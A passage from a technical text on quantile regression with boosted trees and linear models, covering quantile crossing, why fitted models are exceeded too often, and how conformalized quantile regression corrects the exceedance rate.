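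For the five residuals above, s = 1 gives a step of 2.27, close to the reset value of 2. With s = 0.1, the curvature at these residuals is nearly zero, so the step is about 149. To guard against such jumps, Sluijterman and colleagues recommend standardizing the outcomes, setting s between 0.05 and 0.1, capping each leaf value at 0.5, and using a learning rate of 0.05. They also recommend turning off XGBoost's minimum leaf weight, because a leaf's weight is the sum of its second derivatives, which no longer equals the number of cases in the leaf.

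The smoothing moves the minimum slightly. For τ above 0.5, this makes the forecasts a little too high, and a larger s raises them further.

#### Results of the arctan loss

Sluijterman and colleagues compared their loss with XGBoost's leaf reset on six public data sets, ranging from 308 cases to more than 8,000. They predicted ten levels from 0.05 to 0.95 and measured how many outcomes fell between the lowest and highest forecasts, which should be 90%. They also counted how often forecasts at neighboring levels were in the wrong order. The table gives their results for s = 0.1:

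| Data set | Average quantile loss, arctan / reset | Coverage of 90% interval, arctan / reset | Neighboring levels in wrong order, arctan / reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.22 / 0.17 | 97.1% / 88.9% | 0.3% / 20.2% |
| Concrete | 1.4 / 1.5 | 86.1% / 81.3% | 3.2% / 16.1% |
| Kin8nm (robot arm) | 0.040 / 0.041 | 84.3% / 82.3% | 0.6% / 11.0% |
| Boston housing | 0.91 / 0.95 | 83.2% / 76.1% | 0.7% / 18.5% |
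| Yacht | 0.26 / 0.21 | 95.5% / 69.2% | 0.0% / 29.8% |
| Wine | 0.17 / 0.17 | 88.7% / 61.2% | 2.2% / 5.3% |

The arctan loss gave coverage closer to 90% on every data set except energy. The quantile loss was about the same on four data sets and clearly worse on energy and yacht, where the smoothing made the intervals too wide. With s = 0.05, the arctan loss matched the reset on yacht but not on energy.

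On the wine data, the reset's intervals missed 39% of outcomes instead of 10%, although the quantile losses were equal to two decimal places. Sluijterman and colleagues found that the forecasts at the 0.05 level were consistently too high, but only slightly. Wine ratings are whole numbers, which probably raised the miss rate, because a lower limit just above 5 misses every wine rated 5.

They also forecast the load on four Dutch electricity substations one day ahead, using three months of data and 81 inputs. Neither method was consistently better. Coverage ranged from 79% to 88% with the arctan loss and from 77% to 86% with the reset. For one substation, both methods' forecasts were too high at all ten levels. Its training data ran from mid-October to early January, and its test data came entirely from January, when loads were lower. A tree can only output leaf values fitted to past cases,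 so it does not extend a trend beyond them.

The arctan model used the same trees for all ten quantile levels, while the reset model used separate trees for each, so these experiments do not isolate the effect of smoothing. Much of the improvement in ordering may come from the shared trees.

### When quantile forecasts cross

A fitted model can forecast a 95th percentile below its forecast of the 85th, although the true percentiles of a distribution never cross this way. The current XGBoost documentation notes that the library's quantile objective can produce such crossings. Each level has its own trees, which split the data at different points, so chance errors can push the forecast for a lower level above the forecast for a higher one.

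Shared trees make crossing less likely because all quantile levels have the same splits. XGBoost's official example *Prediction Intervals with Quantile and Expectile Regression* includes an experimental option for shared trees. Crossing can still occur. Suppose a leaf contains one case, whose outcome lies midway between the forecasts at 0.85 and 0.95. The gradient pushes the lower forecast up with a strength of about 0.85 and the upper one down with a strength of about 0.05. If the second derivatives are equal, the lower forecast moves 17 times as far and can overtake the upper one.

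The simplest repair is to sort the forecasts for each case and assign them to the levels in ascending order. Suppose the forecast is a at a lower level τ₁ and b at a higher level τ₂, with a greater than b. Swapping them reduces the total quantile loss over the two levels by

(τ₂ − τ₁)(a − b),

whatever the outcome turns out to be. For example, if a model predicts 210 at the 0.85 level and 200 at the 0.95 level, sorting lowers the total loss by 0.1 × 10 = 1. If demand is 205, the total falls from 5.5 to 4.5.

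Sorting puts the forecasts in the right order but doesn't guarantee the right exceedance rate at either level. If all ten forecasts are too low, they are still too low after sorting. Frequent crossings are also a sign that the individual forecasts are imprecise. A shop that trains a model only at τ = 0.9 has no crossings to check, though its forecast may be just as imprecise.

XGBoost's expectile objective avoids crossing by predicting the lowest level and then the gaps between neighboring levels. This does not make expectiles suitable for an exceedance target.

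### Small leaves and high percentiles

A leaf needs many cases to determine a high percentile. The 95th percentile of the residuals in a leaf is the highest residual if the leaf has fewer than 20 cases, and the 99th percentile is the highest if it has fewer than 100.

For example, suppose the residuals in a leaf are exponential with a mean of 1, so their true 95th percentile is 3.00. The table shows how much the reset value varies from sample to sample:

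| Cases in the leaf | Residual that sets the leaf value | Average leaf value | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Highest | 2.83 | 1.24 |
| 20 | Second highest | 2.60 | 0.77 |
| 100 | Sixth highest | 2.90 | 0.41 |

With nine cases, the median would have a standard deviation of only 0.34, so a leaf size that works for the median can be far too small for the 95th percentile. Some software interpolates between neighboring residuals. This changes these figures somewhat, but the leaf value still depends on one or two extreme cases.

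A low learning rate only partly limits the effect of extreme outcomes. If a leaf contains one extreme outcome, a learning rate of 0.05 limits the first correction to 5% of the distance between the forecast and that outcome. But if later trees keep isolating the same cases, the forecast will have covered more than 99.9% of that distance after 200 such rounds.

The splits are also less reliable at high quantile levels. If the current forecast is exactly right at τ = 0.95, a group of 20 cases has a 36% chance of containing no exceedances. The tree may then treat the group's forecast as too high. Each round searches many possible groups, so some will look wrong by chance. This is one reason fitted models tend to have too little coverage on new data.

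Default settings may not prevent this. LightGBM requires at least 20 cases per leaf by default, which is reasonable at τ = 0.9 but too few at τ = 0.99. XGBoost's default minimum leaf weight is 1, and before version 3.4 its quantile objective gave each unweighted case a second derivative of 1, so a leaf could contain a single case. A forecaster can raise these limits or use shallower trees, but either change blurs real differences between cases. Quantile loss on held-out data is a better guide to the right compromise than RMSE.

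### A worked example

scikit-learn's *Prediction Intervals for Gradient Boosting Regression* trains boosted trees on simulated data whose noise is both skewed and heteroscedastic. It draws 1,000 values of x evenly at random between 0 and 10, and generates outcomes as

y = x sin(x) + ε.

The noise ε follows a log-normal distribution, shifted to have a mean of zero. The standard deviation of its logarithm is σ = 0.5 + x/10, so both the spread and the skew increase with x. The margin between the mean and the 95th percentile grows from 1.1 at x = 0 to 8.7 at x = 10.

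The example uses 750 points for training and 250 for testing. It fits one model with squared error and three with the quantile loss, at levels 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95. All four use 200 trees, two levels of splits, at least nine cases per leaf and a learning rate of 0.05. The test results are:

| Model trained on | Quantile loss at 0.05 | Quantile loss at 0.5 | Quantile loss at 0.95 | Mean squared error |
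|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.917 | 0.767 | 0.618 | 6.69 |
| Quantile loss at 0.05 | 0.144 | 1.246 | 2.348 | 15.65 |
| Quantile loss at 0.5 | 0.412 | 0.608 | 0.803 | 5.87 |
| Quantile loss at 0.95 | 4.388 | 2.373 | 0.358 | 35.26 |

At each quantile level, the model trained for that level has the lowest quantile loss. At 0.95, its loss is 42% lower than the squared-error model's. The squared-error model predicts the mean without any margin, so this comparison does not show how well a mean forecast with a tuned margin would have done. As expected, the model for the 95th percentile has by far the highest squared error.

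The median model had a lower squared error on the test data than the model trained to minimize squared error, but a higher one on the training data (9.83 against 7.75). According to the example, a few extreme outcomes strongly influenced the squared-error model, which overfitted them. The median model is a biased estimate of the mean when the noise is skewed, but here its greater stability outweighed this bias.

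#### Coverage of the tuned interval

The example then tunes new models for the 5th and 95th percentiles. For each percentile, a search over learning rates, tree depths and leaf sizes keeps the settings with the lowest cross-validated quantile loss at that level. The selected settings require at least 20 cases per leaf for the 5th percentile but only five for the 95th, so a single high outcome can determine a leaf value in the upper model. The resulting curve for the 95th percentile is much coarser than the one for the 5th, a difference that scikit-learn's developers attribute to outliers.

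The two forecasts form an interval that should contain 90% of outcomes. It contains 90.3% of the training points but only 79.6% of the test points. In the example, resampling the test points 1,000 times without retraining the models gives a 95% range of 73.8% to 84.4% for the test figure, so chance variation in the test points is very unlikely to explain the whole shortfall.

The exceedance rate of the upper forecast can't be calculated from the coverage of this two-sided interval alone. Of the test points, 20.4% fall outside the interval instead of 10%. If the misses were evenly divided, outcomes would exceed the upper forecast about 10% of the time, twice the target. But more of the misses are probably at the lower end, where outcomes are closer together. At x = 5, raising a correct 5th-percentile forecast by 0.1 increases the share of outcomes below it from 5% to 11%, while lowering a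 correct 95th-percentile forecast by 0.1 increases its exceedance rate only from 5% to 5.2%. A forecaster with a one-sided target should therefore count exceedances of the upper forecast separately.

### Quantile regression forests

A random forest trains many trees independently, each on a random sample of the data, and averages their predictions. Nicolai Meinshausen showed in 2006 how to obtain quantiles from the same trees. According to the documentation of the software package endgame, a quantile regression forest trains a random forest as usual but also keeps the training outcomes in each leaf. For a new case, each tree gives equal weight to the training cases in the leaf that the new case falls into. Averaging these weights over all the trees gives an estimate of the whole conditional distribution, and the forecast is its τth quantile.

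One forest therefore provides every level without retraining, and its forecasts cannot cross because they come from a single distribution. Boosting with the quantile loss requires choosing a level in advance, but it selects splits for that level. A standard forest selects splits that reduce squared error, so it may not split on an input that changes the spread of demand without changing its mean. For example, if quiet and busy days had the same average demand but different spreads, the forest would be unlikely to separate them, and its 90th percentile would be too high for the days with less spread and too low for the others. A forest's forecast also cannot exceed the highest outcome in the training data, which matters most at extreme levels.

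## Why fitted quantile models are exceeded too often

The expected quantile loss is lowest at the right percentile, but training minimizes the average loss over a finite set of past cases. The fitted forecast therefore partly follows chance variation in those cases, and new outcomes tend to exceed it more often than they should. *Enhancing Performance and Calibration in Quantile Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) notes that the loss guarantees the right coverage only in the limit of infinite data.

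The effect appears even without a regression model. Suppose the shop stocks enough to meet the 113th-lowest demand from 125 busy days, which is the sample's 90th percentile. If the days are independent and alike, demand on a new busy day is equally likely to fall into any of the 126 gaps below, between and above the past values. Thirteen of these gaps lie above the stock level, so demand exceeds it 13/126 = 10.3% of the time rather than 10%.

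That excess is tiny because the shop estimates only one number from 125 days. Suppose it instead sorts 250 days into fifty groups of five and estimates a 90th percentile for each group. The stock for each group is then the highest of its five past demands. Past demand never exceeds this stock, but demand on a new day exceeds it one time in six, or 16.7%.

### The shortfall in a linear model

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, proved that linear quantile regression has the same problem even when the model is exactly right. With d inputs, n training cases and a level τ above 0.5, coverage on new cases is approximately

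τ − (τ − ½) × d/n.

At τ = 0.9 with ten cases per input, outcomes exceed the forecast about 14% of the time instead of 10%. The bias is larger relative to the target exceedance rate at higher τ. With twenty cases per input, the exceedance rate is 21.5% instead of 20% at τ = 0.8, and 7.3% instead of 5% at τ = 0.95. The bias hardly matters for a small model. With five inputs and 250 days, it is 0.8 percentage points, which is less than the noise in a year's observed rate.

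The proof makes these assumptions:

- The outcome is a linear function of the inputs plus noise that is independent of them.
- The inputs are normally distributed, though they may be correlated.
- The noise has a smooth density that is positive at the target percentile. Its shape is otherwise unrestricted.
- The model has an intercept and no regularization.
- Both d and n are large, and d/n is small.

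Older theory did not reveal the effect because it assumed that the number of inputs stays fixed as the sample grows. Under that assumption, coverage approaches τ, with deviations that shrink like 1/√n. Other results bound the size of the coverage error in finite samples but do not give its direction.

In simulations with 100 inputs, Bai and colleagues found that the formula was accurate for small d/n at levels of 0.9 and 0.95, and for almost every d/n up to 0.5 at a level of 0.8. They also analyzed models with many more inputs than training cases. If the noise is symmetric, such a model fits every training outcome exactly and its coverage on new cases is close to 50%, whatever the target level.

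Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2025), in *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression*, ran a similar simulation with 300 training cases, normal noise and τ = 0.9. They repeated it 100 times for each number of inputs and tested each fit on 2,000 new cases. With one input, the exceedance rate was reliably close to 10%. The bias was visible even with 15 and 30 inputs, which many analysts would consider modest for 300 cases. With 90 inputs, the rate was more than twice the target. The formula gives 12%, 14% and 22% for 15, 30 and 90 inputs.

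### Why the errors do not cancel

A fitted slope is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so it pushes some forecasts up and others down. In the upper tail, these errors reduce coverage on average. Outcomes there become sparser at higher values, so lowering a forecast loses more coverage than raising it by the same amount gains.

Suppose errors in the slopes make the shop's stock 30 units too low on half of its busy days and 30 units too high on the other half. Demand exceeds the low stock 21.7% of the time and the high stock 3.7% of the time. Overall, demand exceeds the stock on 12.7% of busy days, even though the errors in the stock average to zero.

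The distribution function F is concave in the upper tail, so forecast errors with mean zero and variance v reduce coverage by about ½|f′|v, where f′ is the slope of the outcome's density at the percentile. The variance v is proportional to d/n, so the lost coverage is too.

The intercept also has an error, and its direction depends on the noise. Let f be the density of the noise at the percentile, and let

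S = τ(1 − τ)|f′| / (2f²).

If the density is falling at the percentile, errors in the slopes change coverage by about −S × d/n. Bai and colleagues' formula for the intercept implies a further change of (S − (τ − ½)) × d/n. S cancels when the two changes are added, so the total does not depend on the shape of the noise. For normal noise at τ = 0.9, S is 0.33, so the slopes cause about four fifths of the shortfall and the intercept causes the rest. If the noise has an exponential upper tail, S is 0.45, and the intercept raises coverage slightly, but not enough to offset the effect of the slopes.

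Bai and colleagues also proved that slope errors reduce coverage under different assumptions. The spread of the outcome may vary with the inputs, as long as the true percentile is still linear in them. This result requires a level above 0.75, symmetric inputs, and symmetric noise with a single peak. It also assumes the intercept is known, so it does not give a fitted model's total shortfall in coverage.

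#### Why the training data hide the problem

The exceedance rate in the training data does not show that a fitted model will be exceeded too often on new days. For example, a model with 25 coefficients, fitted to 250 days at τ = 0.9, matches demand exactly on about 25 of those days, and its training exceedance rate must lie between 0% and 10%. On average the rate is near the middle of that range, at about 5%, or 12 or 13 days, which is below the 10% target.

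The days on the line make the fitted exceedance rate misleading. A day above the line pulls it up nine times as hard as a day below pulls it down, so the line moves much further to fit high outcomes than low ones. If the shop left out one of the days on the line and refitted the model, demand on that day would lie above the new line about 90% of the time. Leaving out each day in turn would therefore add 22 or 23 exceedances, bringing the total to about 35 days out of 250, or 14%, which matches the formula.

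A forecaster who saw the 5% training rate might conclude that the forecasts were too high and lower them, which would push the true exceedance rate even further above the target.

### Tests on real data

Bai and colleagues trained four kinds of model on six public data sets, at a level of 0.9. The first was linear, and the next two were neural networks, one with 64 units per layer and one with 512. The fourth was a 512-unit network in which they trained only the last layer and left the others at their random starting values. They trained on 80% of each data set and averaged the test coverage over eight random splits. The formula column gives their approximation for the linear model.

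| Data set | Inputs / training cases | Formula | Linear | Network, 64 units | Network, 512 units | 512 units, last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community crime | 100 / 1,599 | 87.5% | 88.6% | 76.5% | 63.1% | 87.9% |
| Bike sharing | 18 / 8,708 | 89.9% | 89.6% | 88.8% | 87.7% | 89.3% |
| School achievement | 39 / 1,728 | 89.1% | 89.5% | 83.1% | 69.7% | 88.1% |
| Medical spending 19 | 139 / 12,628 | 89.6% | 90.1% | 85.5% | 78.6% | 89.0% |
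| Medical spending 20 | 139 / 14,032 | 89.6% | 90.1% | 86.5% | 80.8% | 89.6% |
| Medical spending 21 | 139 / 12,524 | 89.6% | 90.0% | 83.8% | 73.1% | 89.2% |

The linear models' exceedance rates were close to the target, as the formula predicts when there are many cases per input. The wide networks' forecasts were exceeded far too often. On the crime data, outcomes exceeded the wide network's forecast 37% of the time instead of 10%. At a level of 0.95, the rate for the same kind of network was 26% instead of 5%.

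The shortfall depends on more than the number of coefficients. The network with only its last layer trained had 512 coefficients. If the formula applied, its coverage on the crime data would have been about 77%, but it was 87.9%. Many of its randomly generated features probably overlapped, and training may have stopped before making full use of them.

Another test reduced the number of training cases in one of the medical data sets. With five cases per input, the linear model's coverage was 87.2%. To rule out a wrong model as the cause, Bai and colleagues generated artificial outcomes from a linear model with normal noise, using the same inputs. Coverage was still only 87.0%, so the shortfall can occur even when the model is correctly specified. The formula gives 82% at this ratio, so it overstated the shortfall for these inputs. The inputs were not normally distributed, and incomplete training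 may also have contributed to the difference.

Gibbs and colleagues found the same trend for two-sided 90% intervals on the crime data and on a data set of news articles, where the task was to predict how often readers shared each article. Unadjusted quantile regression missed its target by more as they added inputs. They trained on 400 cases from the crime data and 200 from the news data.

### Boosted trees

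The formula does not cover boosted trees. Bai and colleagues left nonlinear models to future work, and there appears to be no published extension to boosting. *Statistical Inference for Gradient Boosting Regression* (2025) proves convergence for boosting algorithms that estimate the mean. *Reliable Real-Time Value at Risk Estimation via Quantile Regression Forest* (2026) shows that a random forest's quantile forecasts converge to the true quantile as data accumulate, but notes that this kind of convergence still allows rare but arbitrarily large errors. Neither result predicts how far coverage will fall short for a given sample and tree size.

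A tree that assigns a separate percentile to each of fifty small groups should have the same problem as the shop in the sorting example, with its fifty groups of five days. Fitting a real tree also uses the outcomes to choose the groups, so the tree can fit chance variation even more closely.

Recent measurements fit this explanation. In *Probabilistic Pretraining for Neural Regression*, Oreshkin, Tavker and Efimov (2025) trained separate boosted-tree models on each of 101 public data sets. The models' intervals should have contained 95% of outcomes. The table shows the XGBoost results for different maximum tree depths, with a learning rate of 0.02. CRPS (the continuous ranked probability score) is twice the quantile loss averaged over all levels.

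| Maximum depth | CRPS | RMSE | Coverage of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.334 | 0.883 | 90.8% |
| 4 | 0.318 | 0.847 | 90.2% |
| 6 | 0.298 | 0.795 | 87.3% |
| 8 | 0.294 | 0.773 | 82.3% |
| 12 | 0.304 | 0.756 | 66.0% |
| 16 | 0.317 | 0.753 | 52.0% |

Coverage fell with each increase in tree depth. RMSE was lowest at depth 16, where the intervals missed 48% of outcomes rather than the intended 5%. Choosing the depth by CRPS instead would give 8, where the intervals still missed almost 18%.

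LightGBM showed the same pattern. With no limit on depth, raising the number of leaves per tree from 5 to 50 lowered CRPS from 0.319 to 0.278 and coverage from 90.6% to 82.6%. For CatBoost, another boosting library, raising the minimum number of cases per leaf from 50 to 200 at depth 7 increased coverage from 87.2% to 89.9%. Oreshkin and colleagues trained these CatBoost models at only three quantile levels and interpolated the others. For a normally distributed outcome, interpolation would make the 95% intervals too wide, so it is unlikely to explain the low coverage.

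*TabReliBench* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested XGBoost 3.2.0 on 81 data sets, each with at most about 5,000 training cases. For each data set, it compared 199 quantile levels with the share of outcomes at or below each forecast and recorded the largest gap. The median gap across data sets was 35 percentage points with XGBoost's usual tree settings and 19 points after a search over 50 configurations. With pretrained neural networks for tabular data, it was about 5 points. XGBoost's 90% intervals were the widest in the comparison but still covered far fewer than 90% of outcomes.

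These figures probably overstate the problem for a forecaster who needs one level and tunes the model for it. Zhao and colleagues used the same number of boosting rounds, at most 256, for all 199 levels. Their models were also poor at ordinary prediction. The untuned version explained a median of 57% of the variance in the outcomes, compared with 85% for another tree-based method. Both sets of measurements predate the new leaf values in XGBoost 3.4, so they do not show how current versions perform.

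### Few cases beyond a high percentile

At high quantile levels, even a model without inputs can miss its target exceedance rate by a wide margin. With 100 past cases and τ = 0.99, the sample percentile is the second-highest outcome. A new outcome exceeds it with probability 2/101, almost twice the 1% target. When nτ is a whole number, the excess over the target rate is τ/(n + 1). Relative to the target, this excess shrinks as the expected number of exceedances in the training data grows. That number is one in this example, and if it were ten, the rate would be about a tenth above the target.

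This cause can also produce a fitted model that is exceeded too rarely. In the example with 100 cases, the true exceedance rate is below 1% in about 26% of samples, because the two highest past outcomes happened to be unusually large. The rate is above 5% in about 4% of samples. The forecaster cannot tell from the training data which kind of sample they have.

Small leaves also cause too many exceedances. In a leaf with 20 cases, a new residual exceeds the reset value for τ = 0.95 about 9.5% of the time instead of 5%.

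### Regularization

Regularization limits how closely a model follows the training data, which usually reduces the shortfall described above. But it also pulls forecasts towards a constant, making some too high and others too low.

Suppose a penalty shrinks the difference between the shop's quiet-day and busy-day stocks by 10%, from 164.1 to 147.7 units, and the intercept adjusts freely. With unlimited data, the fitted stocks are 115.9 units on quiet days and 263.6 on busy days. Demand exceeds these stocks on 5.6% of quiet days and 14.4% of busy days, but the overall rate is still 10%.

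Gibbs and colleagues give a general version for ridge regression, which adds λ times the sum of the squared coefficients to the average loss. Let C be 1 if the outcome is at or below the forecast and 0 otherwise. With many cases per input, the average of xⱼ(C − τ) approaches −2λβⱼ, where βⱼ is the coefficient of input xⱼ. So if a higher xⱼ raises the percentile, coverage is too low when xⱼ is high and too high when it is low. In their experiments, this bias was small compared with the effects of overfitting.

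Stopping a boosted model early is also a form of regularization, and it can make the *overall* exceedance rate too low. After 20 rounds, the shop's boosted model forecasts 129.5 on quiet days and 273.7 on busy ones. Demand exceeds the forecast on 0.2% of quiet days and 11.0% of busy days, or 5.6% overall. The quiet-day forecast starts further from its correct value, so it stays too high for longer.

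Oreshkin and colleagues found overcoverage in some models that fitted poorly. They also trained single models on all 101 data sets together, and these pooled models fitted many of the individual data sets less well. On a wind data set, the 95% intervals of the pooled models from three boosting libraries covered between 97.0% and 98.3% of outcomes, compared with 64.9% to 93.6% for models trained on that data set alone. The pooled XGBoost model covered 94.6% of outcomes across all the data sets, close to the 95% target, but only 62.5% on a data set of house rents.

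### Tuning on the same data

Checking a model on the cases used to fit it makes its coverage look too high. In scikit-learn's example, the intervals covered 90.3% of the training points but only 79.6% of the test points. Models whose settings are chosen by their coverage of the training cases therefore tend to cover too few new cases.

Choosing settings on separate validation data removes much of this bias but doesn't guarantee the target exceedance rate. One reason is that the quantile loss is almost flat near its minimum. If the shop stocks 264.8 on busy days instead of 276.9, demand exceeds the stock 14% of the time instead of 10%, but the expected quantile loss rises by only 2.2%. This difference is easy to miss with a small validation set, and a slightly better fit on other days can outweigh it. If the forecaster compares hundreds of settings, the lowest validation loss will also be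 partly due to luck.

Tuning for the wrong measure can make coverage too high or too low. *Targeted tuning of random forests for quantile estimation and prediction intervals* (2025) found that forests tuned for squared error generally put their 10th-percentile forecasts too high, so more than 10% of outcomes fell at or below them. Forecasts from a variant called generalized random forests tended to be too low. In one setting, increasing the training cases from 2,500 to 50,000 reduced the coverage bias by only about 0.3 percentage points.

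### Changes over time

All the calculations above assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the training cases. The exceedance rate rises if demand grows after the shop fits its model, and falls if demand shrinks. For example, a 10% increase in mean demand on busy days, with the same spread, raises the exceedance rate from 10% to 17.2%, while a 10% decrease lowers it to 5.3%.

Change can therefore produce overcoverage as easily as undercoverage. For example, when the Dutch electricity substation's load fell in January, the forecasts were too high at every level. But even if growth and decline are equally likely, the shop's two rates average 11.2%, for the same reason that slope errors do not cancel.

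More data from the old period does not correct this kind of error. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) studied LightGBM classifiers on data affected by COVID-19. The classifiers predicted sets of categories meant to contain the right one 90% of the time, so the results do not measure quantile forecasts directly. The calibration sets were so large that the correction for their finite size was below 0.003 percentage points, too small to explain the coverage gaps. A forecaster who suspects a change should compare exceedance rates by date, because a random split mixes old and new cases and can hide the change.

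## Correcting the exceedance rate of a fitted model

When outcomes exceed a fitted model's forecasts too often, the forecaster can measure the error on cases the model has not seen and shift the forecasts to correct it. The simplest methods use a calibration set, which is past data reserved for this adjustment.

### Conformalized quantile regression

Yaniv Romano, Evan Patterson and Emmanuel Candès introduced the standard correction in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*. They mainly describe it for two-sided intervals. The one-sided version, which suits an exceedance target, has five steps:

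1. Split the past data into a training set and a calibration set of m cases.
2. Fit a quantile model at level τ to the training set only.
3. Calculate the residual (outcome minus forecast) for each calibration case.
4. Sort these residuals and take the kth smallest, where k = ⌈(m + 1)τ⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.
5. Add that residual to every new forecast.

With 99 calibration cases and τ = 0.9, k is 90. If the 90th-smallest residual is 7, every forecast rises by 7. If the model's forecasts were too high, that residual is negative and the correction lowers them.

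The "+ 1" raises coverage slightly. With 100 calibration cases, k is 91 and coverage on new cases averages 91/101 = 90.1%. Without it, k would be 90, the ordinary 90th percentile of the residuals, and coverage would average 89.1%. The statement of the paper's one-sided theorem omits the "+ 1", but the proof uses it, so a programmer should take the rank from the steps above.

If k is larger than m, the guarantee does not hold for any finite correction. This happens with fewer than 9 calibration cases at τ = 0.9 and with fewer than 99 at τ = 0.99.

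#### Why it works

The proof assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent cases from a single distribution satisfy this. The model was fitted to other data and is applied in the same way to all m + 1 cases, so their residuals are exchangeable too.

If there are no ties, the new residual is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to m + 1. The new outcome is at or below the corrected forecast exactly when its residual is no larger than the kth-smallest calibration residual, which means that its rank is at most k. The probability of this is

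k/(m + 1),

which is at least τ and less than τ + 1/(m + 1). Ties can only raise coverage. In the paper's experiments, corrected random forests covered too many outcomes on two data sets of Facebook comment counts, where many residuals were equal.

The proof does not assume that the model is accurate. A model that ignored its inputs would still meet the target after a large correction, but its forecasts would be poor.

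#### How much the exceedance rate still varies

The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the forecaster might have drawn. A shop has only one calibration set, so its forecasts may be too high or too low for as long as it uses the correction computed from it.

The same ranks determine the size of this variation. Let G be the distribution function of the residuals on new cases. Coverage after the correction is G evaluated at the kth-smallest calibration residual. If the residuals are continuous, applying G to each calibration residual gives a uniform random number between 0 and 1, so coverage is distributed like the kth smallest of m uniform numbers. Coverage therefore has a beta distribution with mean p = k/(m + 1) and variance p(1 − p)/(m + 2).

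| Calibration cases | Standard deviation, τ = 0.9 | 95% range of the exceedance rate, τ = 0.9 | Standard deviation, τ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 3.0 points | 4.9% to 16.6% | 1.0 points |
| 999 | 0.9 points | 8.2% to 11.9% | 0.3 points |
| 9,999 | 0.3 points | 9.4% to 10.6% | 0.1 points |

A forecaster who wants more certainty can choose a higher rank. With 999 cases, taking the 916th-smallest residual instead of the 900th keeps the true exceedance rate at or below 10% in about 95% of calibration sets. But the average rate is then 8.4%, so the forecasts are usually higher than they need to be.

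For a small model, the correction can increase the error in the exceedance rate. The true exceedance rate of a linear model with five inputs, trained on 250 days, has a bias of only 0.8 percentage points and a standard deviation of roughly 1.9 points between samples. If the shop sets aside 62 of those days for calibration, the bias nearly disappears but the standard deviation rises to 3.7 points. Setting aside data for the correction is clearly worthwhile for boosted trees whose coverage is ten or twenty points too low.

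### Correcting a mean forecast the same way

The rank argument also holds for a model trained on squared error, so adding the kth-smallest residual to a mean forecast meets the marginal target as reliably as correcting a quantile model does. But this adds the same fixed margin every day, which leaves the shop's exceedance rates far from 10% on both kinds of day.

Adding a single constant can unbalance quantile forecasts too, correcting the overall exceedance rate but widening the gap between the rates on different kinds of day. Suppose the shop's fitted quantile model forecasts 108 on quiet days and 250 on busy days, when the correct values are 112.8 and 276.9. Demand exceeds these forecasts on 21% of quiet days and 20% of busy days. Adding 9.6 units to every forecast brings the overall rate to 10%. This is twice the correction needed on quiet days and about a third of that needed on busy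 days, so the rates become 3.9% and 16.0%.

Still, quantile models usually start with margins that vary in roughly the right way, and the length of their intervals reflects this. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* compared methods on 11 public data sets, using 20 random splits of each. The intervals were two-sided and meant to cover 90% of outcomes. Before fitting, the paper divided the outcomes by their average absolute value, so an interval length of 1 equals that average.

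| Method | Random forest, length / coverage | Neural network, length / coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Mean forecast with a constant margin | 2.24 / 89.99% | 2.16 / 89.92% |
| Mean forecast with a margin scaled by predicted spread | 1.82 / 89.95% | 1.81 / 89.95% |
| Quantile forecasts, corrected | 1.41 / 90.33% | 1.40 / 90.05% |
| Quantile forecasts, uncorrected | 2.23 / 92.62% | 1.49 / 88.51% |

All the corrected methods covered about 90% of outcomes, as the proof implies, but the intervals from the corrected quantile forecasts were more than a third shorter than those with a constant margin. They were also shorter than the uncorrected quantile intervals, even though the uncorrected models were trained on all the data and the corrected ones on half. Part of that second difference arose because Romano and colleagues tuned the levels at which they trained the corrected forests, and the tuning chose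 less extreme levels than 5% and 95%.

These intervals use one correction for both ends, so they don't control how often outcomes exceed the upper end. Correcting each end separately controls that rate, but it increased the average interval length from 1.40 to 1.58 for neural networks and from 1.41 to 1.57 for forests. A forecaster with a one-sided target needs only the upper correction.

### Corrections that use all the data for fitting

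Setting data aside for calibration worsens the fit most when there are few cases per input, which is also when linear quantile regression has the largest bias. Other methods estimate the bias without a separate calibration set.

#### Raising the training level

The undercoverage formula of Bai and colleagues suggests a quick fix, which is to train at a level somewhat above the target. With d inputs and n cases, a model trained at level a has coverage of about a − (a − ½) × d/n. Setting this equal to τ and solving for a gives

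a = (τ − d/(2n)) / (1 − d/n).

For τ = 0.9 and ten cases per input, a is 0.85/0.9 = 0.944. As a check, the expected coverage at that level is 0.944 − 0.444 × 0.1 = 0.9.

In their November 2025 text, Gibbs and colleagues credit this correction to Bai and colleagues but print the denominator as 1 − d/(2n). This appears to be a misprint. In the same example it gives a level of 0.895, which is below the target and would make undercoverage slightly worse. The main text of Bai and colleagues' paper contains the coverage formula but no formula for the level.

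The correction relies on the same assumptions as the coverage formula, including normally distributed inputs. On one set of medical spending data with ten cases per input, Bai and colleagues measured coverage of 88.7%, while their formula gives 86%. Training at 0.944 would probably have made those forecasts somewhat too high.

There is also a limit to how far raising the training level can lower the exceedance rate. As the level approaches 1, the fitted surface rises until it lies on or above every training case and touches d + 1 of them. If the forecaster left out one of those d + 1 cases and refitted, the surface would drop below it. By exchangeability, a new case lies above the surface with probability (d + 1)/(n + 1). This probability is about 10% with ten cases per input, so with fewer than ten, no training level can meet a 10% target.

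#### Choosing the level by leave-one-out coverage

Gibbs and colleagues replace the formula with a direct measurement. For each candidate level, they calculate the share of training outcomes that would lie at or below the forecast of a model fitted without the case being forecast. They then choose the level whose leave-one-out coverage is closest to τ. In their simulations, this worked with up to one input per ten cases. With more inputs per case, every level gave too little coverage.

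Refitting the model n times for every candidate level would be slow. Gibbs and colleagues avoid this with a by-product of the linear program, a number for each case called its dual variable. It measures how strongly the case pulls the fit up or down:

- τ if the outcome is above the fitted line,
- −(1 − τ) if it is below, and
- a value in between if it is on the line.

They prove that, under mild conditions, the left-out case would lie below the refitted line exactly when its dual variable is negative. Counting the negative values in a single fit therefore gives the leave-one-out coverage. The proof requires continuous outcomes and either slight random noise added to the inputs or a small penalty on the coefficients. They ignored these conditions in their experiments, and the count was still accurate.

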